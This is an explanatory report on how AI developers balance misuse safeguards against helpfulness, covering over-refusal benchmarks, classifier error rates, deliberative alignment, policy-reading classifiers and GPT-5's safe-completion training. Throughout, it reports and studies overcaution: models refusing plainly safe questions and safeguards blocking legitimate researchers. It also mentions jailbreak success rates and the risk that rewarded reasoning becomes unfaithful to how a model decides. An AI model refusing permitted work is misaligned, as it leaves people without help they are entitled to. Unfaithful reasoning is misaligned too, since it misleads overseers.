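# Techniques that narrow the tradeoff between misuse prevention and helpfulness in AI models

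## The tradeoff and how a change in it is measured

Large AI models can write software, plan laboratory work and explain much of the scientific literature. The same abilities can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore add misuse safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from giving material help to someone who intends harm. Some safeguards are trained into the model, so that it declines certain requests. Others are separate from it, such as classifiers, which are usually smaller models that judge whether a request or an answer breaks the developer's policy.

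Safeguards of both kinds also stop people who intend no harm. Researchers call it over-refusal when the model declines a benign request, and a false positive when a classifier blocks a request that its own policy allows. A developer can usually reduce these errors by catching less misuse, or catch more misuse by accepting more errors. Some techniques reduce one problem without worsening the other, but a figure such as "85% fewer blocks" is not enough to identify them.

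### Why safeguards block benign requests

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a borderline question from OpenAI in which a person who runs a small shop asks about common shoplifting methods in order to watch for them. A useful answer lists the methods, but a thief could send the same question and get the same list. This request is dual-use, meaning that its answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. No reading of the text can separate the shopkeeper from the thief when both send identical words, so any rule that stops the thief also stops the shopkeeper. Answering is sensible for shoplifting because the possible harm is small. The choice is much harder when the subject is a dangerous pathogen and a single harmful use could outweigh a great many legitimate ones.

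Much over-refusal occurs simply because a clearly benign request resembles a harmful one. Early safety training made this error common. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers fine-tuned models on human or AI feedback to recognise harmful requests and refuse them. The models learned only to answer a prompt or decline it.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measured how often models refused 250 plainly safe questions. Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. It declined, for example, to say where to buy a can of coke. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%. An early Mistral model refused almost none of the safe questions but complied with more unsafe ones than any other model tested. Adding a protective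 system prompt reduced its unsafe answers but raised full refusals of safe questions from 0.8% to 9.6%. Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals of safe questions to oversensitivity to particular words and phrases.

Researchers later looked for the mechanism. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how stronger refusal training can also make models refuse more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models refuse a harmless query more often when its meaning is closer to phrases they have learned to associate with refusal.

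Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, ask why this happens even when every training label is correct. They compared gradients, the parameter adjustments that each training example produces, in a small version of Llama 2. Harmful examples produce very similar adjustments, which add up along a few directions. Those directions overlap more with the adjustment that would teach the model to refuse a harmless look-alike than with the one that would teach it to answer. A training step on harmful prompts can therefore also make the model more likely to refuse the look-alike. These measurements come from an old model, and newer ones may behave differently. If this explanation is right, better training can remove this kind of error, but the shopkeeper's problem remains until the developer learns something about who is asking.

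### What the safeguards cost a developer

Safeguards reduce helpfulness most directly when a model refuses customers, and the loss grows as models take on longer jobs. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefusalBench* that a refusal at any step ends the run in a protein-design pipeline, where a model runs one scientific program after another. They cite an earlier test in which three of six leading models refused every task. A researcher whose task is refused can move to another provider, possibly one with weaker safeguards, and the developer then loses the customer without making the public any safer.

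The losses also fall unevenly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but kept work such as virology and toxicology off limits. The model is no more useful than before to a virologist whose work is still blocked.

Safeguards also take computing power and time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 defences on six open models and found the most overhead in methods that process each request several times. Most of the defences also lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks, including questions about health and law, a loss that counting refusals would not detect. Delay is a particular problem for a classifier that reads answers, because users expect text to appear as the model writes it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*,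 built their output classifier to judge an answer piece by piece so that users did not have to wait for the whole text. Their system added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model.

Lost trust is harder to price. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, reported one such reversal in June 2026.

### Recall, false positive rate and the frontier

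A typical classifier gives each request or answer a score for how likely it is to be harmful. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system blocks whatever scores above it. Two rates describe the result:

- **Recall** is the share of harmful requests that the safeguard catches.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of benign requests that it blocks.

Raising the threshold lowers both rates. Developers commonly set a maximum false positive rate and choose the threshold with the highest recall within that limit, as Sharma and colleagues did. A developer whose classifier is imprecise may also deliberately set the threshold low enough to block a band of requests that are probably benign, called a safety margin.

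Each threshold gives one pair of rates, and all the pairs together trace a curve. The safety-helpfulness frontier is the curve showing the most harm prevention that available methods can achieve at each level of helpfulness. A given model may lie on the frontier or behind it. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both sides for 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. On one set of prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the benign requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both counts, at 0.80% and 0.16%, so choosing it over Llama involves no tradeoff, at least on these prompts. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of benign requests but answered 29.71% of harmful ones unsafely, so choosing it over Qwen would trade a large loss in safety for a small gain in helpfulness.

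Studies disagree about how closely the two sides move together. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing safe ones. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (-0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance. The reason may be that most models in the earlier study were trained in similar ways at different settings, and so lay along a common curve, while those in the later study differed in how well they distinguished harmful prompts from benign ones. The studies also used different prompts, and several models in the later one complied with harmful prompts so rarely that there was little variation to correlate. Neither figure shows that a particular developer has to sacrifice one side to improve the other.

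### Three changes that all look like fewer refusals

**Better discrimination** moves the frontier. When a safeguard separates harmful from benign more accurately, false positives fall at the same recall, or recall rises at the same false positive rate. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested Claude models on screening biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxin sequences and 38% of the benign ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. The difference in toxin refusals is within sampling error, but the difference in benign refusals is far outside it. On this test, Sonnet 5's extra refusals were no better targeted at toxins than random refusals would have been. If Opus 4.8 had also refused a random third of the sequences it agreed to handle, it would have refused about 84% of toxins and 38% of benign sequences.

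**A looser threshold** moves a safeguard along the frontier. The safeguard blocks less of everything but is no more accurate. *RISA* (2026), which describes a method for correcting a model's refusals, includes a test of several thresholds. A higher refusal threshold slightly reduced over-refusal but also weakened protection on harmful prompts.

**A narrower policy** allows a topic that the developer used to bar, so requests that once counted as violations now count as benign. The decision may well be right, but it does not show that the safeguard has become more accurate, and false positive rates from before and after the change refer to different sets of requests. A fall in blocks, such as the 85% reported for Claude Fable 5, could come from any mixture of the three changes.

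Telling them apart requires measuring both rates before and after the change, on the same requests and under the same policy. It helps to hold one rate constant. For example, Sharma and colleagues held robustness to attack constant and found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer benign chemistry questions, which is evidence of better discrimination.

Some researchers instead combine the rates into a single number. Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. It equals 1 for a perfect safeguard and 0 for one that blocks harmful and benign requests equally often. The *BioFirewall* figures give about 0.45 for Sonnet 5 and 0.70 for Opus 4.8. The index gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of false positives, even though benign requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Also, the "harmful" prompts in *RefusalBench*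 are dual-use requests with a legitimate research framing, so helping a genuine toxin researcher lowers a model's score.

### A worked example

Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful and 9,999,000 benign, and a classifier has a recall of 95%. It catches 950 harmful requests and misses 50. The number of benign requests it blocks depends on its false positive rate. This example uses the rates reported for two successive classifier systems at Anthropic, 0.38% (Sharma and colleagues) and 0.05% (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*).

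| Recall | False positive rate | Harmful requests missed | Benign requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.38% | 50 | 37,996 | 2.4% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 50 | 5,000 | 16.0% |
| 80% | 0.05% | 200 | 5,000 | 13.8% |

Lowering the false positive rate from 0.38% to 0.05% at constant recall is better discrimination, because it spares about 33,000 benign requests and lets through no additional harmful ones. In the bottom row, the developer reaches the same false positive rate more easily, by keeping the old classifier and raising its threshold until recall drops to 80%. Customers would notice no difference between the two changes, but the second increases the number of harmful requests that get through from 50 to 200.

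Even in the best of these cases, five blocks in six hit a benign request. The reason is the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. If π is the base rate, s the recall and q the false positive rate, then

share of blocks that are correct = πs / (πs + (1 − π)q).

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of attempts to predict rare violence, shows that at a base rate of 1%, s must be at least 99 times q for half of any classifier's flags to be correct. At the example's base rate of 0.01%, the required ratio is 9,999. The classifier with 95% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate has a ratio of 1,900. With the same recall, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095% for half of its blocks to be correct.

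The share of correct blocks on a test set is therefore a poor guide to the share in real use. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), for instance, combines 500 benign queries with the 313 harmful prompts of the StrongREJECT test. A classifier with 95% recall and a 0.38% false positive rate would be right in more than 99% of its blocks on that mixture, but in 2.4% of its blocks on the traffic in the example.

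Recall is also hard to measure, because a developer cannot count the harmful requests it failed to notice. Developers estimate it using test sets and paid attackers who search for jailbreaks, inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards. Real attackers adapt, so an estimate based on the attacks testers tried may not hold for new ones.

### Legitimate users whom the policy excludes

Suppose now that the policy bars a whole area of virology because some of the work could make a pathogen more dangerous. A vaccine researcher asks a question in that area and the classifier blocks it, as the policy requires. This is an intended block, so the developer counts it as a harmful request caught. The false positive rate excludes it because that rate covers only requests that the policy allows.

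Suppose 20,000 of the benign requests in the same illustrative 10 million come from virologists doing legitimate work in the barred area, while recall stays at 95% and the false positive rate at 0.05%. The classifier now blocks 19,000 of the virologists' requests and about 4,990 other benign ones. Blocked legitimate requests have risen from 5,000 to roughly 24,000, yet the false positive rate is unchanged. The safeguard also looks much more precise, because the share of blocks that are "correct" under the policy has risen from 16% to 80%.

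The change would show up in one published figure, the flag rate, which is the share of all traffic that the classifier blocks. It rises from 0.06% to 0.25% because it includes intended blocks. However, it doesn't show how many of the blocked users had a good reason to ask, which the developer can't determine without knowing who they are.

### Rates with different denominators

Published rates also differ in what they count. A classifier's rate per request looks small beside its rate per session. If each request carries an independent 0.05% chance of a false positive, a session of 100 requests has about a 4.9% chance of at least one. Real blocks are not independent and tend to cluster among people who work on sensitive subjects, so no fixed formula converts one rate into the other. In the worked example, Anthropic's 0.38% figure was the increase in refusals across a sample of 5,000 conversations,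 while its 0.05% figure was a flag rate on live traffic. The rates of fallback to a weaker model in Claude Fable 5 are per session.

An average over all traffic can hide a high error rate within one field. The classifier that Sharma and colleagues tested on general traffic wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic exam, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. If one request in 200 concerns advanced chemistry, and a classifier blocks a quarter of those and nothing else, its overall block rate is only 0.125%, but a working chemist would find the product close to unusable.

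Results also depend on how refusals are counted. In *BioFirewall*, excluding refusals instead of counting them as detected hazards changed the measured recall by a factor of about ten.

### The public tests

Public tests mostly cover one side of the tradeoff. Three of them measure helpfulness, as the rate at which a model refuses prompts that only look harmful:

- XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe questions, with 200 unsafe ones as a check on models that answer everything.
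- OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, has 80,000 benign look-alikes, a harder subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts as the check.
- FalseReject, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, has a test set of 1,100 prompts that human annotators judged safe to answer in a suitable context.

Two measure harm prevention:

- StrongREJECT, by Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, puts 313 forbidden questions to a model and scores how specific and convincing the answers are. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer with nothing useful in it.
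- HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, covers 510 harmful behaviours and reports the attack success rate, the percentage of attempts that produce the behaviour.

Scores on different tests can't be compared directly. The same group of models refused an average of 6.2% of the prompts in OR-Bench, 12.1% of those in XSTest and 40.5% of those in FalseReject. The FalseReject figure is high partly because the dataset includes only prompts that at least one model had refused. Harm scores depend more on the grader than over-refusal scores do. Al Hasan and Biswas used two AI judges, which largely agreed about over-refusal but often disagreed about whether an answer was harmful.

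The tests also differ from the cases that worry developers most. Souly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing the responses would create no new danger. A good score on StrongREJECT is therefore evidence that a model resists forbidden requests in general, but only weak evidence that it would withhold specialist help with a weapon. Tests for unnecessary refusals have the same limitation, since a model that explains where to buy a can of coke may still refuse to help a virologist.

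## Teaching models to reason from a written policy

In early safety training, models learned from examples that human raters or other models had labeled using a developer's written policy, but they never saw the policy itself. A model had to infer the boundary from the labels and apply that guess immediately to each request. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model on the text of the policy and has it reason about the relevant parts before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar et al., 2024) applied the method to o1 and the other models in OpenAI's o-series, which write out a chain of thought (step-by-step working) before they reply.

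Guan and colleagues attributed both over-refusal and successful jailbreaks largely to models having too little time to reason before answering and learning the rules indirectly, from labeled examples. A model trained on labels can refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and answer harmful requests unlike any in its training. Teaching it the rules directly and giving it time to apply them should make both errors rarer.

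### The two training stages

OpenAI's public announcement, *Deliberative alignment* (2024), describes the procedure. It starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but not yet trained for safety. Developers take prompts labeled by type of risk, add the relevant part of the policy to the system prompt, and have the model write a chain of thought and an answer. Another model, also given the policy, grades the results, and the developers keep the good ones. They then delete the policy from the system prompts and fine-tune the model on the prompts, reasoning and answers. Because the policy is no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn the rules to reproduce reasoning that cites them.

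Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) explain in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that including the policy in every prompt makes prompts long and answers slow, and that the model may still miss the relevant instruction. Training the policy into the model avoids these problems, but the developer must retrain the model when the policy changes.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers more prompts, a judge model with access to the policy scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, a commentary on the method, notes that OpenAI selected for good reasoning only in the fine-tuning stage. Rewarding the reasoning during reinforcement learning could teach a model to write whatever scores well, even if it had little to do with how the model reached its answer.

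OpenAI published part of o1's reasoning about one disguised request. The user wanted an untraceable way to pay for a pornographic website so that the police could not find them. The model worked out the request, recognized that running such a site might be legal, and refused because the user wanted to evade the police. A filter that looked only for suspicious words could have missed this request or blocked an ordinary question about payments for a legal business.

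### Evidence for improvement on both sides

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two of the public tests: XSTest, which measures over-refusal, and StrongREJECT with added jailbreaks, which measures harm prevention. The StrongREJECT metric, goodness@0.1, scores a model on the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks tried on each prompt. OpenAI reported that o1 advanced the frontier, meaning no comparison model matched it on both tests.

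Every model took the same two tests, so the joint gain could mean that o1 is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. However, o1 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training, and a more capable model might do better on both tests anyway. A later paper, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), reports results on the same tests for a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on a small set of examples from economic games, with no safety policy in them. This model resisted jailbreaks far better than the original and had the highest XSTest score in the comparison. A joint gain on these two tests can therefore come from training without a written policy.

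Guan and colleagues provide more direct evidence from ablations, in which they left out parts of the training. They found that fine-tuning gave the model a strong tendency to reason about safety and that reinforcement learning then refined this reasoning. This supports the view that the method contributed to the gains, but it does not show how much of o1's lead over other companies' models came from the method.

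A small outside test, reported in *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), found a less favourable pattern. Researchers gave o1-preview and GPT-4o 20 adversarial prompts, some harmful and some benign. They judged 3 of o1-preview's responses unsafe, compared with 7 of GPT-4o's, but o1-preview over-refused twice and GPT-4o never did. Two refusals are too few to establish a difference. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were designed for models that do not reason, so attackers could be expected to find others that work against a chain of thought.

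Pathmanathan and Huang tried the method on open models, using seven reasoning models as teachers and six smaller models as students. A larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. The students were also inconsistent. For many prompts that drew an unsafe answer, more than half of eight new attempts were safe. The unsafe answers were closer to the student's behaviour before training, which suggests that the new reasoning had only partly replaced the earlier behaviour. Choosing the attempt least like the original model cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three tests. It also lowered scores on two tests of general ability by about 8% and 11%, and required generating eight answers for each one delivered. OpenAI generated its examples with the same kind of model that it was training, so the mismatch between teacher and student may not apply to o1.

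### A classifier that takes the policy as an input

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight classifiers with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as a public version of Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool. Ordinary classifiers and those trained on a written constitution both learn their policy from labelled examples, so changing the policy means retraining them. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer supplies the policy along with the text to be judged, so they can change the policy by editing it.

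Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, give an example of a borderline request that shows how this could work. An instructor wants a cybersecurity assignment in which students attack a simple website that they host themselves. Suppose the developer's policy bars attack code in general but allows it for a controlled teaching environment, provided that the code could not easily be reused against real systems. The request would then go through these steps:

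1. The developer's software sends the policy as the system message, followed by the instructor's request.
2. The classifier reasons that the general ban covers the request, that the students' own site fits the teaching exception, and that code written for such a simple site would be hard to reuse elsewhere.
3. It gives a verdict. In Mozilla.ai's software for running gpt-oss-safeguard, the reply ends with either VIOLATION or SAFE, and here it should be SAFE.
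4. The developer decides what to do with the verdict, and can read the reasoning to see whether the policy needs rewording.

Under a cruder policy that bars all attack code, the same classifier should block the instructor's request. If the request named a company's live website, the classifier should return VIOLATION under either policy. But under the less crude policy, a criminal who copied the instructor's message word for word would also get SAFE. A policy can reduce this risk by basing the decision on what the code could do, which the classifier can assess, rather than on who is asking.

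### Accuracy

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the classifiers with Safety Reasoner, gpt-5-thinking (a general-purpose model), and the open models OpenAI built them from. In the internal test, each model judged a text under several policies at once and got credit only if every judgement was correct. For the two public datasets, the report uses F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct).

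| Model | All policies judged correctly | OpenAI's 2022 moderation data, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The first column understates how accurately the models judge each policy. If a test used ten policies, a model that judged each one correctly 92.6% of the time, independently, would get all ten right in only about 46% of cases. The training clearly helped, since the larger classifier beat the model it came from by almost 14 percentage points. None of the three measures separates recall from the false positive rate, so the gain could have come from catching more harm, blocking less benign text or both.

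OpenAI states that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a paper about a competing classifier, also reports higher scores for Qwen3Guard, a classifier trained on fixed categories. Qwen3Guard averages 81.3 on standard tests with 0.6 billion parameters and 83.6 with 8 billion, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b averages 80.9. These tests don't measure the ability to follow a new policy, which is the main reason to choose gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer whose policy rarely changes loses little by using the smaller Qwen3Guard.

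OpenAI also warns that the written reasoning can contain made-up material, including rules that are not in the policy. A developer who reads it to find out why a request failed could therefore correct the wrong rule.

### Long policies and unfamiliar rules

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of policy reading in *SafePyramid*. They wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations and asked models to list every rule the conversation broke. The first policy had independent rules, the second added exceptions and conditions, and the third had a similar structure but used invented concepts that could not have appeared in any model's training data. The table shows how often each model listed exactly the right rules.

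| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| Invented concepts | 33 | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

These figures overstate how often a safeguard would wrongly block or allow something, because it often needs to know only whether a request breaks any rule. But a policy needs exceptions to be precise enough to let the cybersecurity instructor through, and gpt-oss-safeguard almost always made a mistake when applying a full policy with exceptions. The last column shows that when the researchers gave the classifier one rule at a time, together with the other rules that affected it, its score on the second policy rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. This suggests that it could apply most rules but could not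 keep track of how a long list of them fitted together.

Reasoning did not always stop models from reacting to surface features. Zhang and colleagues found that even GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a chatbot as endorsing a statement that it had quoted or denied. When a policy had exceptions, models often noticed a phrase that seemed to trigger an exception but overlooked the context that ruled it out. In a misuse policy, that mistake would let a harmful request through.

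*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) offers one remedy, a classifier that first picks the applicable policy from an editable tree and then judges the case under that policy alone. It classified 93.7% of 7,033 cases correctly, taking an average of 58 milliseconds per case. This accuracy is not comparable with the *SafePyramid* scores, because labeling a case safe or unsafe is much easier than listing every rule it breaks.

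### The cost of reasoning at the time of use

A reasoning classifier has to process the policy and then generate its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. OpenAI says that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some of its launches. To limit this computation in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers with high recall and sends only the content they flag to Safety Reasoner. In some other cases, Safety Reasoner runs in the background while the user receives the answer, and the system intervenes if Safety Reasoner finds a problem. The user doesn't have to wait for the check, but may already have read some of the harmful text.

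Suppose the small classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and flags 5% of benign ones. The reasoning model then confirms 95% of the harmful requests it receives and clears 90% of the benign ones. The combined system has a recall of about 94% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, and the reasoning model, which takes more compute, reads only about one request in 20. The first stage needs high recall because the reasoning model can correct its false positives but not its misses.

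The delay can be large without such a filter. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports 4.4 seconds per query for GuardReasoner-8B, a classifier that writes out its reasoning. The paper's own model, CoLaGuard, does the intermediate steps in its internal activations and took 0.34 seconds, with nearly the same accuracy. With those steps switched off, CoLaGuard still beat an ordinary classifier of the same size by 5.4 points, and the steps added another 2.9. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on examples of reasoning, which does not slow the classifier down in use. *RealGuard* (2026), a later classifier of the same type, took 57 milliseconds per query.

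Some researchers doubt that classifiers need to reason. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compared classifiers built on the same base model with and without a chain of thought, and found no measurable gain in accuracy from reasoning. Reasoning changed the classifier's initial verdict on only about 5% of inputs and used roughly 100 times as much computation. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that reasoning improved average accuracy but reduced recall at very low false-positive rates. Developers need such low rates in practice, so a classifier with higher average accuracy can perform worse once deployed. One possible explanation is that reasoning makes a classifier overconfident in its verdict, so it gives clear and doubtful cases similar scores.

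*SafePyramid* helps to show when extra reasoning is worthwhile. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason barely changed its results on independent rules. On the broader measure that gives credit for nearly correct lists, the extra time added 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and 14.5 on those with invented concepts. Reasoning helps most when the classifier has to work out how complicated or unfamiliar rules apply, and much less when it only has to recognise a familiar kind of harm.

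### Whether more reasoning reduces over-refusal

The evidence does not show that longer reasoning generally makes a model less likely to refuse harmless requests. When *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) added an instruction to think step by step to prompts for four families of models, the effect on false refusals was small and inconsistent. The content of the safety training mattered much more. Models trained on responses that gave only the reasons for declining, without a statement of refusal, answered far more of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

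Adding a detailed policy to the prompt can make over-refusal worse. When Jin and colleagues did this with two Llama 3 models and Deepthought-8B, a small reasoning model, all three became less helpful on XSTest. The researchers suggest that the rules made the models focus on alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company, the kind of mistake that reasoning about policy is supposed to prevent.

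Models trained to reason in different ways can also differ greatly in how often they answer benign prompts. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), a model trained to draft and then check its answers responded to 96.4% of the benign XSTest prompts, while one trained with STAIR-DPO responded to 64.0%. The STAIR-DPO model was slightly safer on StrongREJECT without jailbreaks, but the other model resisted jailbreaks better on average, so its greater helpfulness did not come from generally weaker protection.

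The amount and variety of training data also matter. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models without safety training seldom refused harmless requests, mainly because they tried to solve any problem they received, harmful or not. Safety training on 500 examples made them refuse too many harmless requests. Expanding the set to 3,000 examples almost eliminated these refusals without making the models less safe, probably because the models saw a wider range of harmful and harmless requests.

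### Requests the policy does not foresee

OpenAI reported that deliberative alignment generalised well to situations unlike those in training. But Jin and colleagues found that, given a long list of rules, their models focused on the hazards it named and made mistakes about other harmful requests. Under one type of jailbreak, adding the rules to the prompt raised the attack success rate against the smaller Llama model from 44% to 78% but lowered it against Deepthought-8B from 84% to 56%. The Llama models had no training in extended reasoning, which may be why the rules hindered them more than they helped.

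Replacing most of the rules with worked cases, which showed how to judge particular requests, lowered the success rates in the same jailbreak test to 72% and 48%. But the Llama model was still much easier to attack with the cases in its prompt than with no safety instructions.

Training on the reasoning worked better for Llama than putting it in the prompt. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, its attack success rate was 38% with rules and 30% with cases. Deepthought-8B barely improved, with rates of 80% and 79%. Training Deepthought-8B simply to refuse lowered its rate to 51%, but also made it much less willing to answer safe questions. These were small models with little training, and a leading developer could probably do better.

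When neither rules nor cases determine a request's purpose, a model can still choose how much detail to give. Guan and colleagues noted that deliberative alignment allowed finer control over whether a model answers fully, gives a safe partial answer or refuses. OpenAI later built safe-completion training for GPT-5 on the same method.

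## Safe-completion training in GPT-5

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier OpenAI models, including o3, were trained to judge from a request whether the user meant harm, and then to either answer in full or refuse. Safe-completion training focuses on the safety of the answer instead, so the model may respond to a questionable request as long as its response would not materially help someone who intends harm.

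*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of the older approach with two requests for the electrical specifications needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it with calculations and a parts list. The other is blunter, and o3 refused it in a single sentence. o3 would therefore have helped an attacker who happened to use the first wording and refused a fireworks technician who used the second. Given the first wording, GPT-5 withheld the specifications. It referred the user to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template with no numbers.

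GPT-5 did not need to know whether the user was the technician or the attacker. A limited answer can work better than a rule of either complying fully or refusing whenever general information helps legitimate users a lot and attackers little. For example, a car owner who wants to know how thieves operate does not need step-by-step instructions. The advantage shrinks when legitimate users need the same details as attackers, as professionals often do.

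### Three kinds of response

The method keeps the two stages of deliberative alignment: fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. Each training prompt belongs to a category, such as illicit behaviour or privacy, and each category has its own policy.

The new element in the fine-tuning stage is the choice that the model has to make. Deliberative alignment told it to comply or refuse, whereas safe-completion training offers three options:

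- **A full answer**, if the request is harmless.
- **A limited answer**, if the policy restricts the subject without ruling it out. The model gives general guidance and leaves out operational detail.
- **A refusal with alternatives**, if the model cannot safely meet even part of the request. It declines politely, gives a short reason and suggests something else.

In one published training example, a user asks whether they can pay for gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds in their bag. The model's reasoning identifies this as a request for help with theft. The model declines, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds. That suggestion is a weak alternative, and the fireworks answer offers much more. The fireworks answer could be classed as either a limited answer or a refusal with alternatives, which shows how hard the options are to distinguish in practice.

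OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour at the same time. Under the old policy, the model refused any request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, and any request that too closely resembled one. Under the new policy, the model must avoid responses that would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, for example by giving a procedure or solving a practical problem. More general information is acceptable, so the model may give a broad overview of well-known car-theft methods. The change should also help the shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods.

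The user's intent still matters. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the policy requires a refusal even when the information they ask for is general enough to give to anyone else.

### The reward

In the reinforcement learning stage, reward models read the prompt and the final answer, without the chain of thought, and produce two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score, *s*, is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation, with values in between for borderline and minor violations. The helpfulness score, *h*, is high if the answer does what the user asked or if it helps indirectly, through a well-explained refusal and relevant alternatives. The reward is their product:

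*r* = *h* × *s*

The table applies the formula to four possible answers to the fireworks request. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Response | Helpfulness (*h*) | Safety (*s*) | Reward (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with all specifications | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Limited answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

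The limited answer gets the highest reward, so training makes such answers more likely. For a harmless request, a full answer would score 1.0 on both measures, so training would not favor withholding anything.

Multiplying the scores prevents helpfulness from making up for a severe violation, because any answer with a safety score of 0 scores 0 overall. If OpenAI had instead used a weighted average with 70% of the weight on helpfulness, the full answer would have scored 0.73 and the limited answer 0.72, and training would have favoured the unsafe full answer.

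The reward can, however, favour an answer with a minor violation if it is much more useful than the safe alternative. If a limited answer is perfectly safe and has a helpfulness of 0.6, a full answer with a helpfulness of 1.0 earns more whenever its safety score is above 0.6. This threshold falls as the limited answer becomes less helpful. The training therefore relies heavily on the reward model recognising serious violations and scoring them close to zero.

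The formula also gives a bare refusal almost no credit. In the table, a bare refusal scores as low as a full unsafe answer, although it does no harm. OpenAI relies on the credit for indirect help to make a good refusal score clearly higher than an unsafe answer.

### The two comparisons

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, collecting four responses to each prompt from each model. About two thirds of the prompts concerned illicit behaviour, which includes cybercrime and biological and chemical weapons. The rest concerned hate, sexual content and sensitive information.

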